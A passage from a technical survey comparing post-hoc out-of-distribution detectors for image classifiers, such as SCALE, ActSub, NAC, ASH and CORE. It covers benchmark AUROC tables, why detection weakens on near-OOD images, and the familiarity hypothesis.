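SCALE can score two images differently even if the classifier gives them the same logits. Suppose a class has weights of 1 and 1 for two features. The activations (3, 3) and (6, 0) both give a logit of 6. If SCALE divides the sum of the activations by the largest one to get r, then r is 6/3 = 2 for the first image and 6/6 = 1 for the second. Multiplying the logits by e^r gives 44.3 and 16.3.

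Zöngür and colleagues regard this as interference from directions in feature space that hardly affect the output. Their method, ActSub, applies a singular value decomposition to the final layer's weight matrix to rank directions by how strongly they influence the logits. It then splits the activation vector into a decisive part, along the directions the classifier relies on, and an insignificant part, along the rest. The split is set so that the two parts have about the same average length on training images.

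In the example, the decisive direction is (1, 1), and the decisive part of both vectors is (3, 3), so shaping treats the two images identically. A separate score measures how closely the direction of each insignificant part, (0, 0) or (3, −3), matches the most similar images in a random tenth of the training set. ActSub multiplies the two scores, using a tuned exponent to balance them.

Like ActSub, ViM examines directions outside a main subspace, but it selects those along which the training features vary least, whereas ActSub selects those the classifier uses least. ActSub's directions include the one that raises all logits equally, which changes the energy score but not the softmax probabilities.

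The two scores have different strengths. On the four older ImageNet sets, shaping only the decisive part gave an AUROC of 98.67% on iNaturalist but 89.09% on Textures, where ordinary SCALE reached 97.37%. The insignificant part alone reached 98.33% on Textures. Combining the two scores gave 97.66% on Textures and an average of 96.74% over the four sets, compared with 95.71% for SCALE. On OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark, Zöngür and colleagues report larger gains on near-OOD than far-OOD data.

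ActSub requires training data and a linear final layer. It also leaves the problem of signs unsolved, because projecting a vector of positive activations onto the decisive directions can produce negative values. The scaling ratio may therefore lose its simple meaning even in a ReLU network.

### Absolute scaling

Kim and colleagues repair the ratio directly by replacing each activation with its absolute value:

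r_abs = (sum of all |aⱼ|) / (sum of the |aⱼ| above their p-th percentile).

With absolute values, the ratio is 15/9 for all three vectors in the table of mixed signs, which gives a factor of 5.29. In a ReLU network, absolute scaling is identical to SCALE. An earlier fix set negative activations to zero before computing the ratio, which gives the three vectors factors of 5.29, 3.14 and 2.72. This prevents cancellation but ignores strong negative activations.

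Kim and colleagues compared the versions on seven ImageNet networks with unrectified activations. The table shows average AUROC over OpenOOD's five test sets for four of them.

| Version | ViT-B/16 | SwinV2-B | EfficientNet-B1 | DeiT3-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no shaping | 72.05% | 72.82% | 66.60% | 77.71% |
| SCALE | 68.31% | 51.24% | 50.79% | 80.49% |
| Negative values set to zero in the ratio | 78.73% | 76.72% | 67.30% | 80.19% |
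| Absolute values in the ratio | 81.59% | 81.05% | 80.89% | 80.49% |

Taking absolute values greatly improves AUROC on three of these networks but leaves it unchanged on DeiT3-B. On that network, the corrected ratio separated ID from OOD images less clearly. The correction makes r a proper measure of concentration again, but it doesn't guarantee that ID images are less concentrated than OOD images.

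The full method also subtracts a penalty from r_abs. The penalty depends on what share of the contributions to the largest logit, measured by absolute size, is negative. If the contributions are 5, 3 and −2, the share is 2/(5 + 3 + 2) = 0.2. OOD images tend to have a higher share, perhaps because their features fit the predicted class less well. The penalty raised AUROC from 81.59% to 82.92% on ViT-B/16 and from 90.24% to 90.65% on the ResNet-50.

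The method needs no training data, but distance-based detectors still do better on unrectified networks. Kim and colleagues measured 86.77% for the Mahalanobis detector on ViT-B/16, more than their own method scored. On ResNet-50, their method did better, scoring 90.65% against 66.58% for Mahalanobis.

### Does shaping measure typicality?

Scaling simplifies the energy score in a way that makes its two ingredients visible. A large factor multiplies the gaps between logits, so softmax gives almost all the probability to one class and the energy score nearly equals the largest logit. Kim and colleagues found that after scaling, the largest logit accounted for at least 99.7% of the energy score on average in every network they reported in full. If the biases are small, this means

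scaled energy ≈ exp(r) · (largest original logit).

The logarithm of the SCALE score is therefore roughly r, which measures how evenly an image activates the layer, plus the logarithm of the largest logit, which is an ordinary measure of confidence. Regmi gives a similar explanation, that scaling works because it combines two complementary signals.

SCALE uses information from the part of the feature vector at right angles to the predicted class's weights, but reduces it to one number that doesn't depend on which neurons are active. For example, if the predicted class weights two neurons equally, the vectors (3, 3) and (6, 0) differ only in that part, yet SCALE gives them different scaling factors. Yang and colleagues, who proposed the CORE detector, look in this part for evidence that an image belongs to the training distribution. They argue that activation shaping never uses it and only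 improves the confidence signal, which is too strong a claim for SCALE.

That number compares an image's activations with one another, not with training data. NAC gives low coverage to any state that training data rarely produced, whether its value is too high or too low, while SCALE always gives a larger factor to the flatter vector. If training images typically look like (2.4, 2.2, 2, 1.8, 1.6), the even vector (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) may never have occurred in training. Yet keeping any two of its activations gives r = 2.5 and a factor of 12.2, higher than the typical vector's 8.8. The score therefore measures typicality only to the extent that familiar images have flatter activations, as they seem to on the ImageNet ResNet-50 but not on CIFAR-10.

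ReAct sets its limit from ID data, but one limit for the whole layer gives little information about which states are normal for a particular neuron. RAS stores a much fuller profile of typical activations, then uses it to remove an image's deviation from that profile rather than to measure the deviation. A score based on the size of the deviation would be closer to WeiPer's pooled histograms. AdaSCALE compares an image with ID validation images, but mainly on how stable their activations are under small changes.

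Of the methods here, only ActSub directly measures whether an image's features resemble those of training images. It does this in a component that applies no shaping, using a nearest-neighbour score on the feature directions that have little effect on the classifier's output. On Textures, this score provided evidence that the shaped logits had lost.

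## How the detectors compare on standard benchmarks

Many of the results so far come from papers that used different networks and test sets, so they can't show which detector is best. OpenOOD v1.5 tests many detectors on the same classifiers and images, and Liu and colleagues followed its protocol when they tested NAC. The table combines results from both and gives the average AUROC over the far-OOD sets, four for each CIFAR classifier and three for ImageNet.

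| Detector | Who ran the tests | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | OpenOOD | 90.73% | 77.76% | 85.23% | 86.04% |
| Energy | OpenOOD | 91.21% | 79.77% | 89.47% | 78.98% |
| Mahalanobis | OpenOOD | 89.72% | 69.39% | 74.25% | 92.60% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | OpenOOD | 92.20% | 82.92% | 86.38% | 92.60% |
| KNN | OpenOOD | 92.96% | 82.40% | 90.18% | 90.81% |
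| ViM | OpenOOD | 93.48% | 81.70% | 92.68% | 92.84% |
| ReAct | OpenOOD | 90.42% | 80.39% | 93.67% | 85.69% |
| ASH | OpenOOD | 78.49% | 80.58% | 95.74% | 51.55% |
| NAC-UE | NAC's own authors | 94.60% | 86.98% | 95.29% | 93.16% |

Zhang and colleagues produced the ResNet figures for every detector except NAC. Some of them helped develop the energy score, KNN, ViM and ReAct, but the team ran all the detectors under the same rules. Each ViT-B/16 figure is the average of the three per-dataset figures that Liu and colleagues list. For detectors other than NAC, those figures come from OpenOOD's implementations.

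The ASH row probably shows ASH-B, the version that gives all surviving activations the same value. Zhang and colleagues' figures for ASH, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets together, are 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 88.7% on ImageNet. Guglielmo and Masana measured 77.50% and 88.75% for ASH-B, and rather higher values for ASH-S.

### One average over two networks

Liu and colleagues' main claim is that NAC beats 21 earlier detectors on all three benchmarks. They base this claim on far-OOD sets, which they chose because that part of OpenOOD is well defined and other studies use it. On CIFAR-10, NAC leads ViM by 1.12 points, with standard deviations over three training runs of 0.50 for NAC and 0.24 for ViM. On CIFAR-100, NAC leads the relative Mahalanobis distance by 4.06 points.

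On ImageNet, the claim holds only when results are averaged over the two networks. The next table compares NAC with the best of the 21 other detectors in each case. Two of these detectors have not been described yet. OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult, adds an "unknown" class to the output, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Average of the two |
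|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | ASH 97.07%, NAC 96.52% | Relative Mahalanobis 96.10%, NAC 93.72% | OpenMax 93.49%, NAC 95.12% |
| OpenImage-O | ASH 93.26%, NAC 91.45% | Mahalanobis 92.38%, NAC 91.58% | ViM 91.34%, NAC 91.52% |
| Textures | ViM 97.97%, NAC 97.90% | SHE 92.65%, NAC 94.17% | ViM 94.29%, NAC 96.04% |

NAC has the highest AUROC in only one of the six combinations of network and test set, but its average over the two networks is the highest on each of the three test sets. On OpenImage-O, for example, it ranks third on the ResNet-50 and fourth on the ViT-B/16 but has the highest average.

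The average across networks favors detectors that perform consistently, which is useful to someone who has not yet chosen a network. ASH averages 95.74% on the ResNet-50 but is close to guessing on the ViT-B/16, where its pruning rule is applied to negative activations. For an engineer who already has a ResNet-50, the ViT-B/16 result is irrelevant, and ASH and NAC are about equally good. The 0.45-point gap between them comes from a single trained network, and the order could easily reverse on another.

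### Rankings that reverse

ASH ranks last of the nine detectors on CIFAR-10, first on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and last again on the ViT-B/16. MSP, the oldest and simplest score, scores 12 points higher than ASH on CIFAR-10 but more than 10 points lower on the ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis detector ranks last on the ResNet-50 but is within 0.6 points of the top on the ViT-B/16. Only NAC and ViM are among the best four in every column.

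Zhang and colleagues likewise found no detector that consistently beat the others, which they attribute partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. Researchers who develop a method mainly on ImageNet can easily settle on a rule that suits networks trained on ImageNet.

Both the dataset and the network depth change between the CIFAR and ImageNet results in the table, from 18 layers to 50, so either could explain the reversal. The ImageNet-200 benchmark uses a ResNet-18, as the CIFAR benchmarks do, but has the same OOD sets as ImageNet. Its far-OOD ranking is still similar to the ResNet-50 ranking on ImageNet. ASH leads with 93.90%, and the relative Mahalanobis distance (88.06%) falls below MSP (90.13%), although it beats MSP by five points on CIFAR-100. Depth is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The training classes, image size and OOD sets all change at once between the CIFAR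 and ImageNet benchmarks, so any of them could explain the reversal.

Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the network matters more than the dataset. The difference between the two ImageNet columns fits that suspicion, but the ImageNet-200 results fit it less well.

### NAC on Places365

NAC's largest lead is on CIFAR-100, but its average there includes a very poor result on Places365, where 15 of the 21 other detectors, including MSP, do better. NAC's FPR95 on Places365 is 73.57%, compared with 53.57% for the relative Mahalanobis distance.

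| Detector, CIFAR-100 classifier | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC, four blocks | 93.15% | 92.40% | 89.32% | 73.05% |
| Gram matrices, many layers | 80.71% | 95.55% | 70.79% | 46.38% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 98.21% | 53.76% | 69.75% | 42.27% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 79.74% | 84.89% | 83.65% | 83.40% |
| Energy | 79.18% | 82.03% | 78.35% | 79.52% |
| MSP | 76.08% | 78.42% | 77.32% | 79.22% |

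Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the CIFAR-100 classifier's low accuracy, which they think makes its neurons less stable. NAC reaches 91.85% on Places365 with the more accurate CIFAR-10 classifier. They offer the same explanation for NAC's smaller gains on ImageNet.

This explanation fits poorly with the rest of their results. NAC does well on the ImageNet ResNet-50, which is even less accurate. Its lead over other detectors is also almost four times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-100 lead would be small if low accuracy reduced it. Unstable neurons should also hurt detection on digits, since the same network processes digits and landscapes. Moving from the CIFAR-10 to the CIFAR-100 classifier lowers NAC's score by only 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.7 on SVHN and 6.3 on Textures, but by 18.8 on Places365. The relative Mahalanobis distance loses 13.5, 7.0, 8.6 and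 8.1 points on the same datasets, respectively.

The choice of layers is a more likely cause. On CIFAR-100, NAC depends on its early, appearance-sensitive blocks, which probably separate scenes from CIFAR photographs poorly. The table's other two detectors that use early layers do even worse on Places365, scoring below 50% despite excellent results on one set of digits. The relative Mahalanobis distance, energy and MSP use only the end of the network, and their results vary by about five points at most. Early layers may not be the only cause, though, because ViM uses only the penultimate layer and still drops to 75.85% on Places365.

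It is less clear why the last block is nearly useless by itself on CIFAR-100 when it works well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One possible reason is that its steepness was set too high. Liu and colleagues selected 50 for this block, the lowest of the five values they tried for deep layers.

### What tuning data can do

MSP, the energy score at a temperature of 1 and the two Mahalanobis detectors in the main table need no tuning, but the other detectors do. The 1,763 OOD photographs used to tune them on ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the test sets. An engineer would rarely have tuning data that so closely resembles the unfamiliar images a system will later receive.

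If the shared source directly helped the tuned detectors, they should improve most on OpenImage-O. On the ResNet-50, three of the four show the opposite pattern in their gains over the untuned energy score.

| Detector | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +5.71 | +2.81 | +4.09 |
| ASH | +6.44 | +4.20 | +8.20 |
| NAC | +5.89 | +2.39 | +9.20 |
| ViM | −1.07 | +1.44 | +9.27 |

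The table makes it unlikely that detectors gained much from features specific to OpenImage-O, but tuning on that set may still have helped them. Its photographs are so varied that settings chosen on it may also suit the other two sets, which would improve the results in all three columns.

The CIFAR benchmarks tune detectors on Tiny ImageNet photographs of objects, which look quite different from the digits and textures in the far-OOD sets. NAC still does very well on the digits and textures. It does worst on Places365, whose scenes probably look more like the tuning images. The tuning search may therefore not have included any settings that separated CIFAR-100 images from other photographs.

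A poor choice of the steepness α hurts detection far more than a poor choice of the number of bins or the density required for full coverage. Liu and colleagues varied each setting separately for the last block of the CIFAR-10 classifier, where the best combination reaches an AUROC of 93.21%. The AUROC stayed above 89% with between 10 and 1,000 bins, and above 90% over a 500-fold range of the required density. Even these moderate losses can put the block behind the energy score's 91.21%. Setting α ten times too high lowers the AUROC by 38 points, compared with about one point for setting it ten times too low. Without OOD images to tune on, an engineer would do better to start with a low α.

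Guglielmo and Masana tested more generally whether tuning is worthwhile by comparing Ranked Activation Shift, which needs no tuning, with seven alternatives on eight combinations of dataset and network. They tuned the other shaping methods on held-out OOD data. Ranked Activation Shift had the highest AUROC in five of the eight combinations and the lowest FPR95 in seven. Tuning helped most clearly on the ImageNet ResNet-50, where SCALE was well ahead. On three newer ImageNet networks, two ConvNeXts and the ViT-B/16, none of the alternatives matched Ranked Activation Shift, even with tuning.

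### CORE and the effect of calibration data

Three papers from 2026 compare detectors on a wider range of networks. None includes NAC in its main tables, so the NAC figures above come from its developers' own tests.

Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other detectors on two CIFAR-100 and three ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors, averaged over eight near and far OOD sets per classifier. CORE combines the energy score with the direction of the features' remainder. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images, and COMBOOD adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis distance.

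| Detector | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3% | 77.2% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| KNN | 81.5% | 80.8% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% | 72.7% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 81.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 78.1% | 86.7% | 71.0% | 85.0% | 80.4% |
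| NNGuide | 81.5% | 79.0% | 85.9% | 80.0% | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| COMBOOD | 87.7% | 85.1% | 76.7% | 71.2% | 81.7% | 80.5% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.9% |

CORE has the highest average and never does badly. Combining its two parts also works better than using either alone on all five classifiers, which counts against Li and colleagues' doubts about combined scores. On the ResNet-50, for example, energy alone scores 82.0%, the direction of the remainder alone scores 84.3%, and their sum scores 86.7%.

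In the two cases Yang and colleagues plot, the correlations between the two parts were 0.30 and 0.40, low enough for the sum to help but too high for the parts to be independent. They argue that the parts fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular components of the feature vector, but the geometry doesn't guarantee this. Perpendicular components can still rise and fall together from image to image, and the energy score includes the logits of all the other classes, which also depend on the remainder.

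The comparison also depends on how much training data each detector may use. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues allowed only about 1% of the training set, roughly 13 images per class. This suits CORE, which needs little more than one average direction per class, but greatly disadvantages detectors that search for neighbours. With the full training set, KNN's AUROC on the ViT-B/16 rises from 44.8% to 77.8%, so the small sample accounts for most of the failure that Yang and colleagues attribute to hubness.

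COMBOOD improves almost as much when it uses all the training data. It reaches 82.4%, 83.7% and 89.9% on the three ImageNet networks, and its average over all five classifiers rises to 85.8%, ahead of CORE's 85.3%. But COMBOOD's average is inflated by two of the CIFAR-100 test sets, resized versions of LSUN and iSUN, where it scores about 99%. OpenOOD excludes the resized LSUN because of its obvious artefacts. If both sets are left out of the ResNet-18 average, the two detectors are level. CORE needs only about 8 megabytes of stored data for ImageNet, while COMBOOD needs an index of about 10 gigabytes.

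The Swin-B result also depends on the choice of test sets. On OpenOOD's three far-OOD sets, CORE averages 95.5% and the normalised Mahalanobis detector 95.4%. CORE's overall lead comes mostly from SSB-hard and two sets of scene photographs, Places and SUN, which OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark doesn't use.

COMBOOD averages 87.0% on the four far-OOD sets of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same as NAC, although energy, KNN and ViM all score one to two points lower in COMBOOD's test than in OpenOOD. Like NAC, COMBOOD draws on many layers and scores much higher on SVHN (97.9%) than on Places365 (76.2%), where it is just below the energy score's 77.3% in the same test.

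### The best current scores

Kim and colleagues tested their absolute scaling method on ten ImageNet networks without using training data. It averaged 85.81% over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, about a point more than the best shaping method that uses training data. On CIFAR-10, its far-OOD average works out at 93.1%, between KNN and ViM in the main table. Kim and colleagues say it trails several baselines on CIFAR-100.

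Small gaps between results in different papers are weak evidence that one detector is better than another, even when the benchmark has the same name. For example, Kim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.43% for the energy score with a CIFAR-10 classifier and MNIST as the out-of-distribution data, while the OpenOOD figure is 94.32%.

With that caution, these are the highest averages among the post-hoc detectors compared so far.

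| Classifier | Test sets | Leading results |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4 far-OOD | NAC 94.60%, or 95.80% with tuned block weights |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4 far-OOD | NAC and COMBOOD, both 87.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 far-OOD | ASH 95.74%, WeiPer 95.54%, NAC 95.29% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5 near-OOD and far-OOD | AdaSCALE 91.62% (Guglielmo and Masana), absolute scaling 90.65% (Kim and colleagues) |
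| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 3 far-OOD | NAC 93.16%, ViM 92.84% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5 near-OOD and far-OOD | Mahalanobis 86.77% (Kim and colleagues) |

The best five-set average on the ImageNet ResNet-50 has improved by only two or three points since ASH appeared in 2022. On the ViT-B/16, a detector from 2018 still outperforms the newest shaping methods.

Retraining the classifier can raise these scores, but not reliably. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, which changes the training loss, reaches a far-OOD average of 96.74%, higher than any post-hoc detector in the table. On ImageNet, the best special training method that Zhang and colleagues tested reaches 92.18%, well behind ASH on an ordinary ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues applied NAC to three ImageNet classifiers trained with such methods. NAC beat each method's own detector by 3 to 10 points, but its best result, 94.61%, was lower than the 95.29%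 it achieves on the ordinary network.

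## Why detection gets worse close to the training distribution

Most of the scores compared so far come from far-OOD sets. Every post-hoc detector that Zhang and colleagues ran on the ImageNet ResNet-50 did worse on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. The table gives average AUROC for eight of these detectors.

| Detector | Far-OOD | Near-OOD | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 95.74% | 78.17% | 17.6 |
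| ReAct | 93.67% | 77.38% | 16.3 |
| ViM | 92.68% | 72.08% | 20.6 |
| KNN | 90.18% | 71.10% | 19.1 |
| Energy | 89.47% | 75.89% | 13.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 86.38% | 76.99% | 9.4 |
| MSP | 85.23% | 76.02% | 9.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 74.25% | 55.44% | 18.8 |

Methods newer than MSP lose most of their advantage over it on near-OOD images. ASH leads MSP by more than ten points on far-OOD images but by only two on near-OOD images. ViM leads by seven points on far-OOD images but trails by four on near-OOD images.

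Later methods have narrowed the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD detection but have not closed it. WeiPer, which adds pooled histograms to a softmax score, reaches 80.05% on the near-OOD sets. *Activation Matters* (2026) reports 84.53%, about twelve points below its far-OOD average of 96.43%. Regmi's near-OOD average for AdaSCALE is not comparable with these figures because it includes ImageNet-O as well as SSB-hard and NINCO.

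### How much of the drop is real

OpenOOD's curators grouped the ImageNet test sets by detection results, which accounts for some of the gap. Sorting new classes by their similarity to the training classes gives a fairer test. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) tested a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet with two existing groups of 1,000 new classes each, one easy and one hard. The maximum logit's AUROC was 81.8% on the easy group and 73.2% on the hard one. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 63.5% to 51.5%, so the drop does not depend on OpenOOD's grouping.

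On CIFAR-100, where the curators sorted the sets by content, the drop depends on the detector.

| Detector, CIFAR-100 classifier | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| Energy | 80.91% | 79.77% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.15% | 82.92% |
| ViM | 74.98% | 81.70% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.69% | 69.39% |
| Gram matrices | 51.66% | 73.36% |

MSP and energy do slightly better on the near-OOD photographs than on the far-OOD digits, textures and scenes, but the Gram detector, which mainly measures texture and style, does 22 points worse. Far-OOD images differ from the training data in appearance as well as content. Detectors that benefit most from the difference in appearance therefore lose the most on near-OOD images, which lack it.

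### NAC on near-OOD data

Liu and colleagues report near-OOD results for NAC only on CIFAR-10, the easiest of their three benchmarks. The nearest-neighbour detector comes closest to NAC's performance there.

| OOD set, CIFAR-10 classifier | NAC, AUROC | KNN, AUROC | NAC, FPR95 | KNN, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.78% | 89.73% | 35.06% | 37.64% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.98% | 91.56% | 26.53% | 30.37% |
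| Average | 90.88% | 90.64% | 30.80% | 34.01% |

NAC and KNN differ by 0.24 points in average AUROC, and the standard deviations over three training runs are 0.25 for NAC and 0.20 for KNN, so they perform about equally on this metric. NAC's FPR95 is 3.2 points lower, which is well outside the variation between runs. The two results are compatible because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images. NAC probably gives very low scores to fewer ID images, which matters to an engineer who has to accept 95% of them.

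On CIFAR-10, NAC's AUROC falls by 3.7 points from the far-OOD to the near-OOD sets, while KNN's falls by 2.3, so NAC loses most of its far-OOD advantage over KNN. This result is weak evidence about CIFAR-100, where NAC needs its early blocks, or about ImageNet, where other detectors lose far more AUROC.

### New objects with familiar parts

Dietterich and Guyer hypothesize that logit-based detectors work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, rather than the presence of anything new in the image. They offer this "familiarity hypothesis" as an explanation for both the success and the failure of these detectors.

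In the earlier classifier of cats and trucks, the cat logit is the sum of the whisker and fur activations, and the truck logit is the sum of the wheel and window activations. A typical cat has a cat logit of 3 + 2 = 5. A bicycle might have a wheel activation of 2 and nothing else, so its largest logit is 2 and it is easy to detect. A fox might have whisker and fur activations of 2.8 and 2, which gives a cat logit of 4.8. The fox is harder to detect because this is close to a typical cat's logit, and neither logit includes the features that distinguish a fox from a cat.

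Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images from the six training classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, while images from the other four classes had about six.

They then checked whether the missing features belonged to the object or to the background:

1. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses.
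2. For each test image of a known class, they blurred the object and left the background alone.
3. They compared each feature's activation before and after blurring. If blurring lowered it on average, they counted the feature as one that responds to the object's presence.
4. For each image of a held-out class, they measured how far each feature's contribution to the largest logit fell below its average for known images of that class.

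For the image with the smallest maximum logit, the contributions fell short by 7.5 in total. Features that respond to the object and have a positive weight accounted for 6.2 of this. Across all 857 images of held-out classes, the same group of features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. Some of the held-out images with the largest maximum logits activated these features more strongly than the average known image did, and these are the images a logit-based detector accepts.

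This result follows partly from arithmetic. A logit is a sum of contributions, and the largest logit is usually large because of its positive ones, so a small maximum logit has to come mostly from weak positive contributions. The blurring test also shows that the weak features are ones that respond to the object, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to mistake new classes for very similar known ones with high confidence. It arranges new classes by their number of steps from the known classes in a label hierarchy, so that researchers can test detectors at increasing distances.

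Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because the logit uses only the features relevant to each class. It did, by 22 to 36 points on their small datasets and by 18 to 22 on ImageNet. But logit-based scores do not always beat distance-based ones. In Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD tests on CIFAR-10, KNN reached 90.64% and the relative Mahalanobis distance 89.80%, compared with 87.58% for the logit-based energy score.

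Neuron activation coverage (NAC) can miss near-OOD images if they differ from training images mainly by lacking familiar features. The neurons for those features are then off or only weakly on, which is common in training. For example, a wheel neuron is off in every training image without wheels, so its histogram has many examples in the "off" bin, and a truck-like object without wheels does not lower the score at that neuron. An image with six strong features instead of ten can therefore put every neuron into a well-covered state. A fox can do the same, because its whisker and fur activations are normal for a cat. NAC's score falls only if the image also produces unusual intermediate activation values, unusual neuron influences on the output, or unusual states in an earlier block.

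### Features the classifier never learned

Under the familiarity hypothesis, the network has no useful detector for what is new. Li and colleagues tried to measure how often this is true by giving a detector information it would never have in practice. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the penultimate features of four ImageNet classifiers, using labelled ID and OOD examples, and tested it on held-out examples from the same two sources. One of the OOD sets was ImageNet-OOD, which was designed to separate new classes from changes in appearance.

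Even the oracle could not clearly separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues count the difference between its AUROC and 100% as irreducible error, caused by OOD images whose features are indistinguishable from those of ID images. This error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD for their largest model, DINOv2, a transformer trained on an internet-scale image collection.

The limit is not quite irreducible, because the oracle draws a flat boundary through the penultimate features and a curved boundary might do better. It also does not strictly apply to NAC with four blocks, because earlier layers can contain information that the network discards before the penultimate layer. However, early layers mostly carry information about appearance, which is least useful when images of the new objects look like ordinary photographs.

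A second source of error is features that are present but irrelevant. Li and colleagues computed principal directions from ID and OOD features together, then searched for the number of directions, from 32 to 256, that gave the Mahalanobis detector its best AUROC on a particular OOD set. Using only these directions raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, but a choice that worked for one OOD set failed on others. With one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist images.

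A score that averages over neurons may change little when a new class affects only a few of them. If a new class changes 40 of a layer's 2,048 neurons and leaves the rest in ordinary states, the layer's average coverage falls by at most 0.02. Examining only those 40 neurons could reveal a large change, but a different new class would require a different 40.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the information is lost in the final layer. Training gives a small weight to any feature that does not help distinguish the known classes. A feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.05 to a logit, even if that activation never occurs in the training data. Their "attenuation hypothesis" is that small weights help separate known classes but also suppress evidence about unknown ones. COSTARR therefore uses the features both before and after they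 are multiplied by the weights, and removing either set made detection worse.

NAC partly shares this blind spot. If all the weights of a penultimate-layer neuron are tiny, its influence is tiny too, and its state hardly changes however strongly it fires. Raising the steepness would help, but the setting applies to the whole block, and a value that suits neurons with tiny weights may push the other neurons' states to 0 or 1. The influence weighting that helps NAC on far-OOD data might therefore help less with an object whose only unusual features are ones the classifier ignores.

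The effect also appears in anomaly detection. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose novel features the pretrained network captures poorly. It proposes treating the parts of an image that familiar features cannot explain as separate evidence of an anomaly.

### Typical states and the direction of a shift

Li and colleagues object more generally that typicality is the wrong quantity to measure, because detection means deciding whether an input more probably comes from the training distribution or from some other one. That decision requires the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), and a model of the training data provides only p(x | ID).

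Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number x. ID values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. The ID density is highest at 0 and symmetric around it, so using it as a familiarity score gives −2 and 2 the same score, even though OOD values are rarely near −2. A score that falls as x rises separates ID from OOD values better. Li and colleagues point out that a bell curve centred infinitely far to the left gives such a score, although it is the worst possible description of the ID data.

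Not knowing the direction hurts detection more as the two distributions get closer. The table gives the AUROC of both scores for three values of the OOD mean.

| OOD mean | Score that falls as x rises | ID density as the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 53.8% |

In this example, if the directional score is better than chance by a, the density score is better than chance by only 2a². A directional advantage of 0.42 corresponds to a density advantage of 0.36, but a directional advantage of 0.14 corresponds to a density advantage of only 0.04. A small shift moves some OOD values out of the densest region and others into it, and the two effects nearly cancel.

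Coverage is a capped density, so a single NAC neuron behaves much like the last column. MSP and energy behave more like the middle column, since they rely on OOD inputs lowering the top probability or the logits. That may be why they degrade less than ViM, KNN and Mahalanobis on near-OOD ImageNet images.

It cannot be the full explanation, because KNN and NAC beat energy on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets. Real detectors also combine many features. If a thousand neurons each had an advantage of one or two points and made independent errors, their average would separate the groups well. But the errors of neurons in one layer are far from independent, so averaging removes less of the noise.

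Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features between modelling the data well and detecting OOD images. They started with the class means and covariance of features from an ImageNet ResNet-50, then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. With each step, the model described the ID features less well but detected OOD images better.

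Logit-based scores rely on OOD inputs differing from training inputs in a particular direction, which can be the wrong one. On the striped images in Textures, all the logit scores that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance, perhaps because stripes are a strong cue for several ImageNet classes. Textures is a far-OOD benchmark, but this is a near-OOD failure, because what counts as near depends on the features the classifier uses.

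The argument shows that no score computed from ID data alone can be best for every kind of OOD input, but such scores can still be useful. An AUROC of 76% on near-OOD ImageNet images is poor but well above the 50% expected by chance, and an engineer who has no examples of future unknowns cannot compute the ratio.

### Mislabelled test images

A detector also gets a low score if some of the "OOD" test images show known classes. Large image collections usually give each photograph one label, even if it shows several things. For example, a picture labelled as a kind of harness that is not among the training classes may also show a dog, which is.

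Suppose a share c of the OOD images really belongs to the ID classes, and the detector scores these images like any other ID image. It orders them correctly against ID images half the time, so

measured AUROC = (1 − c) · true AUROC + c · 50%.

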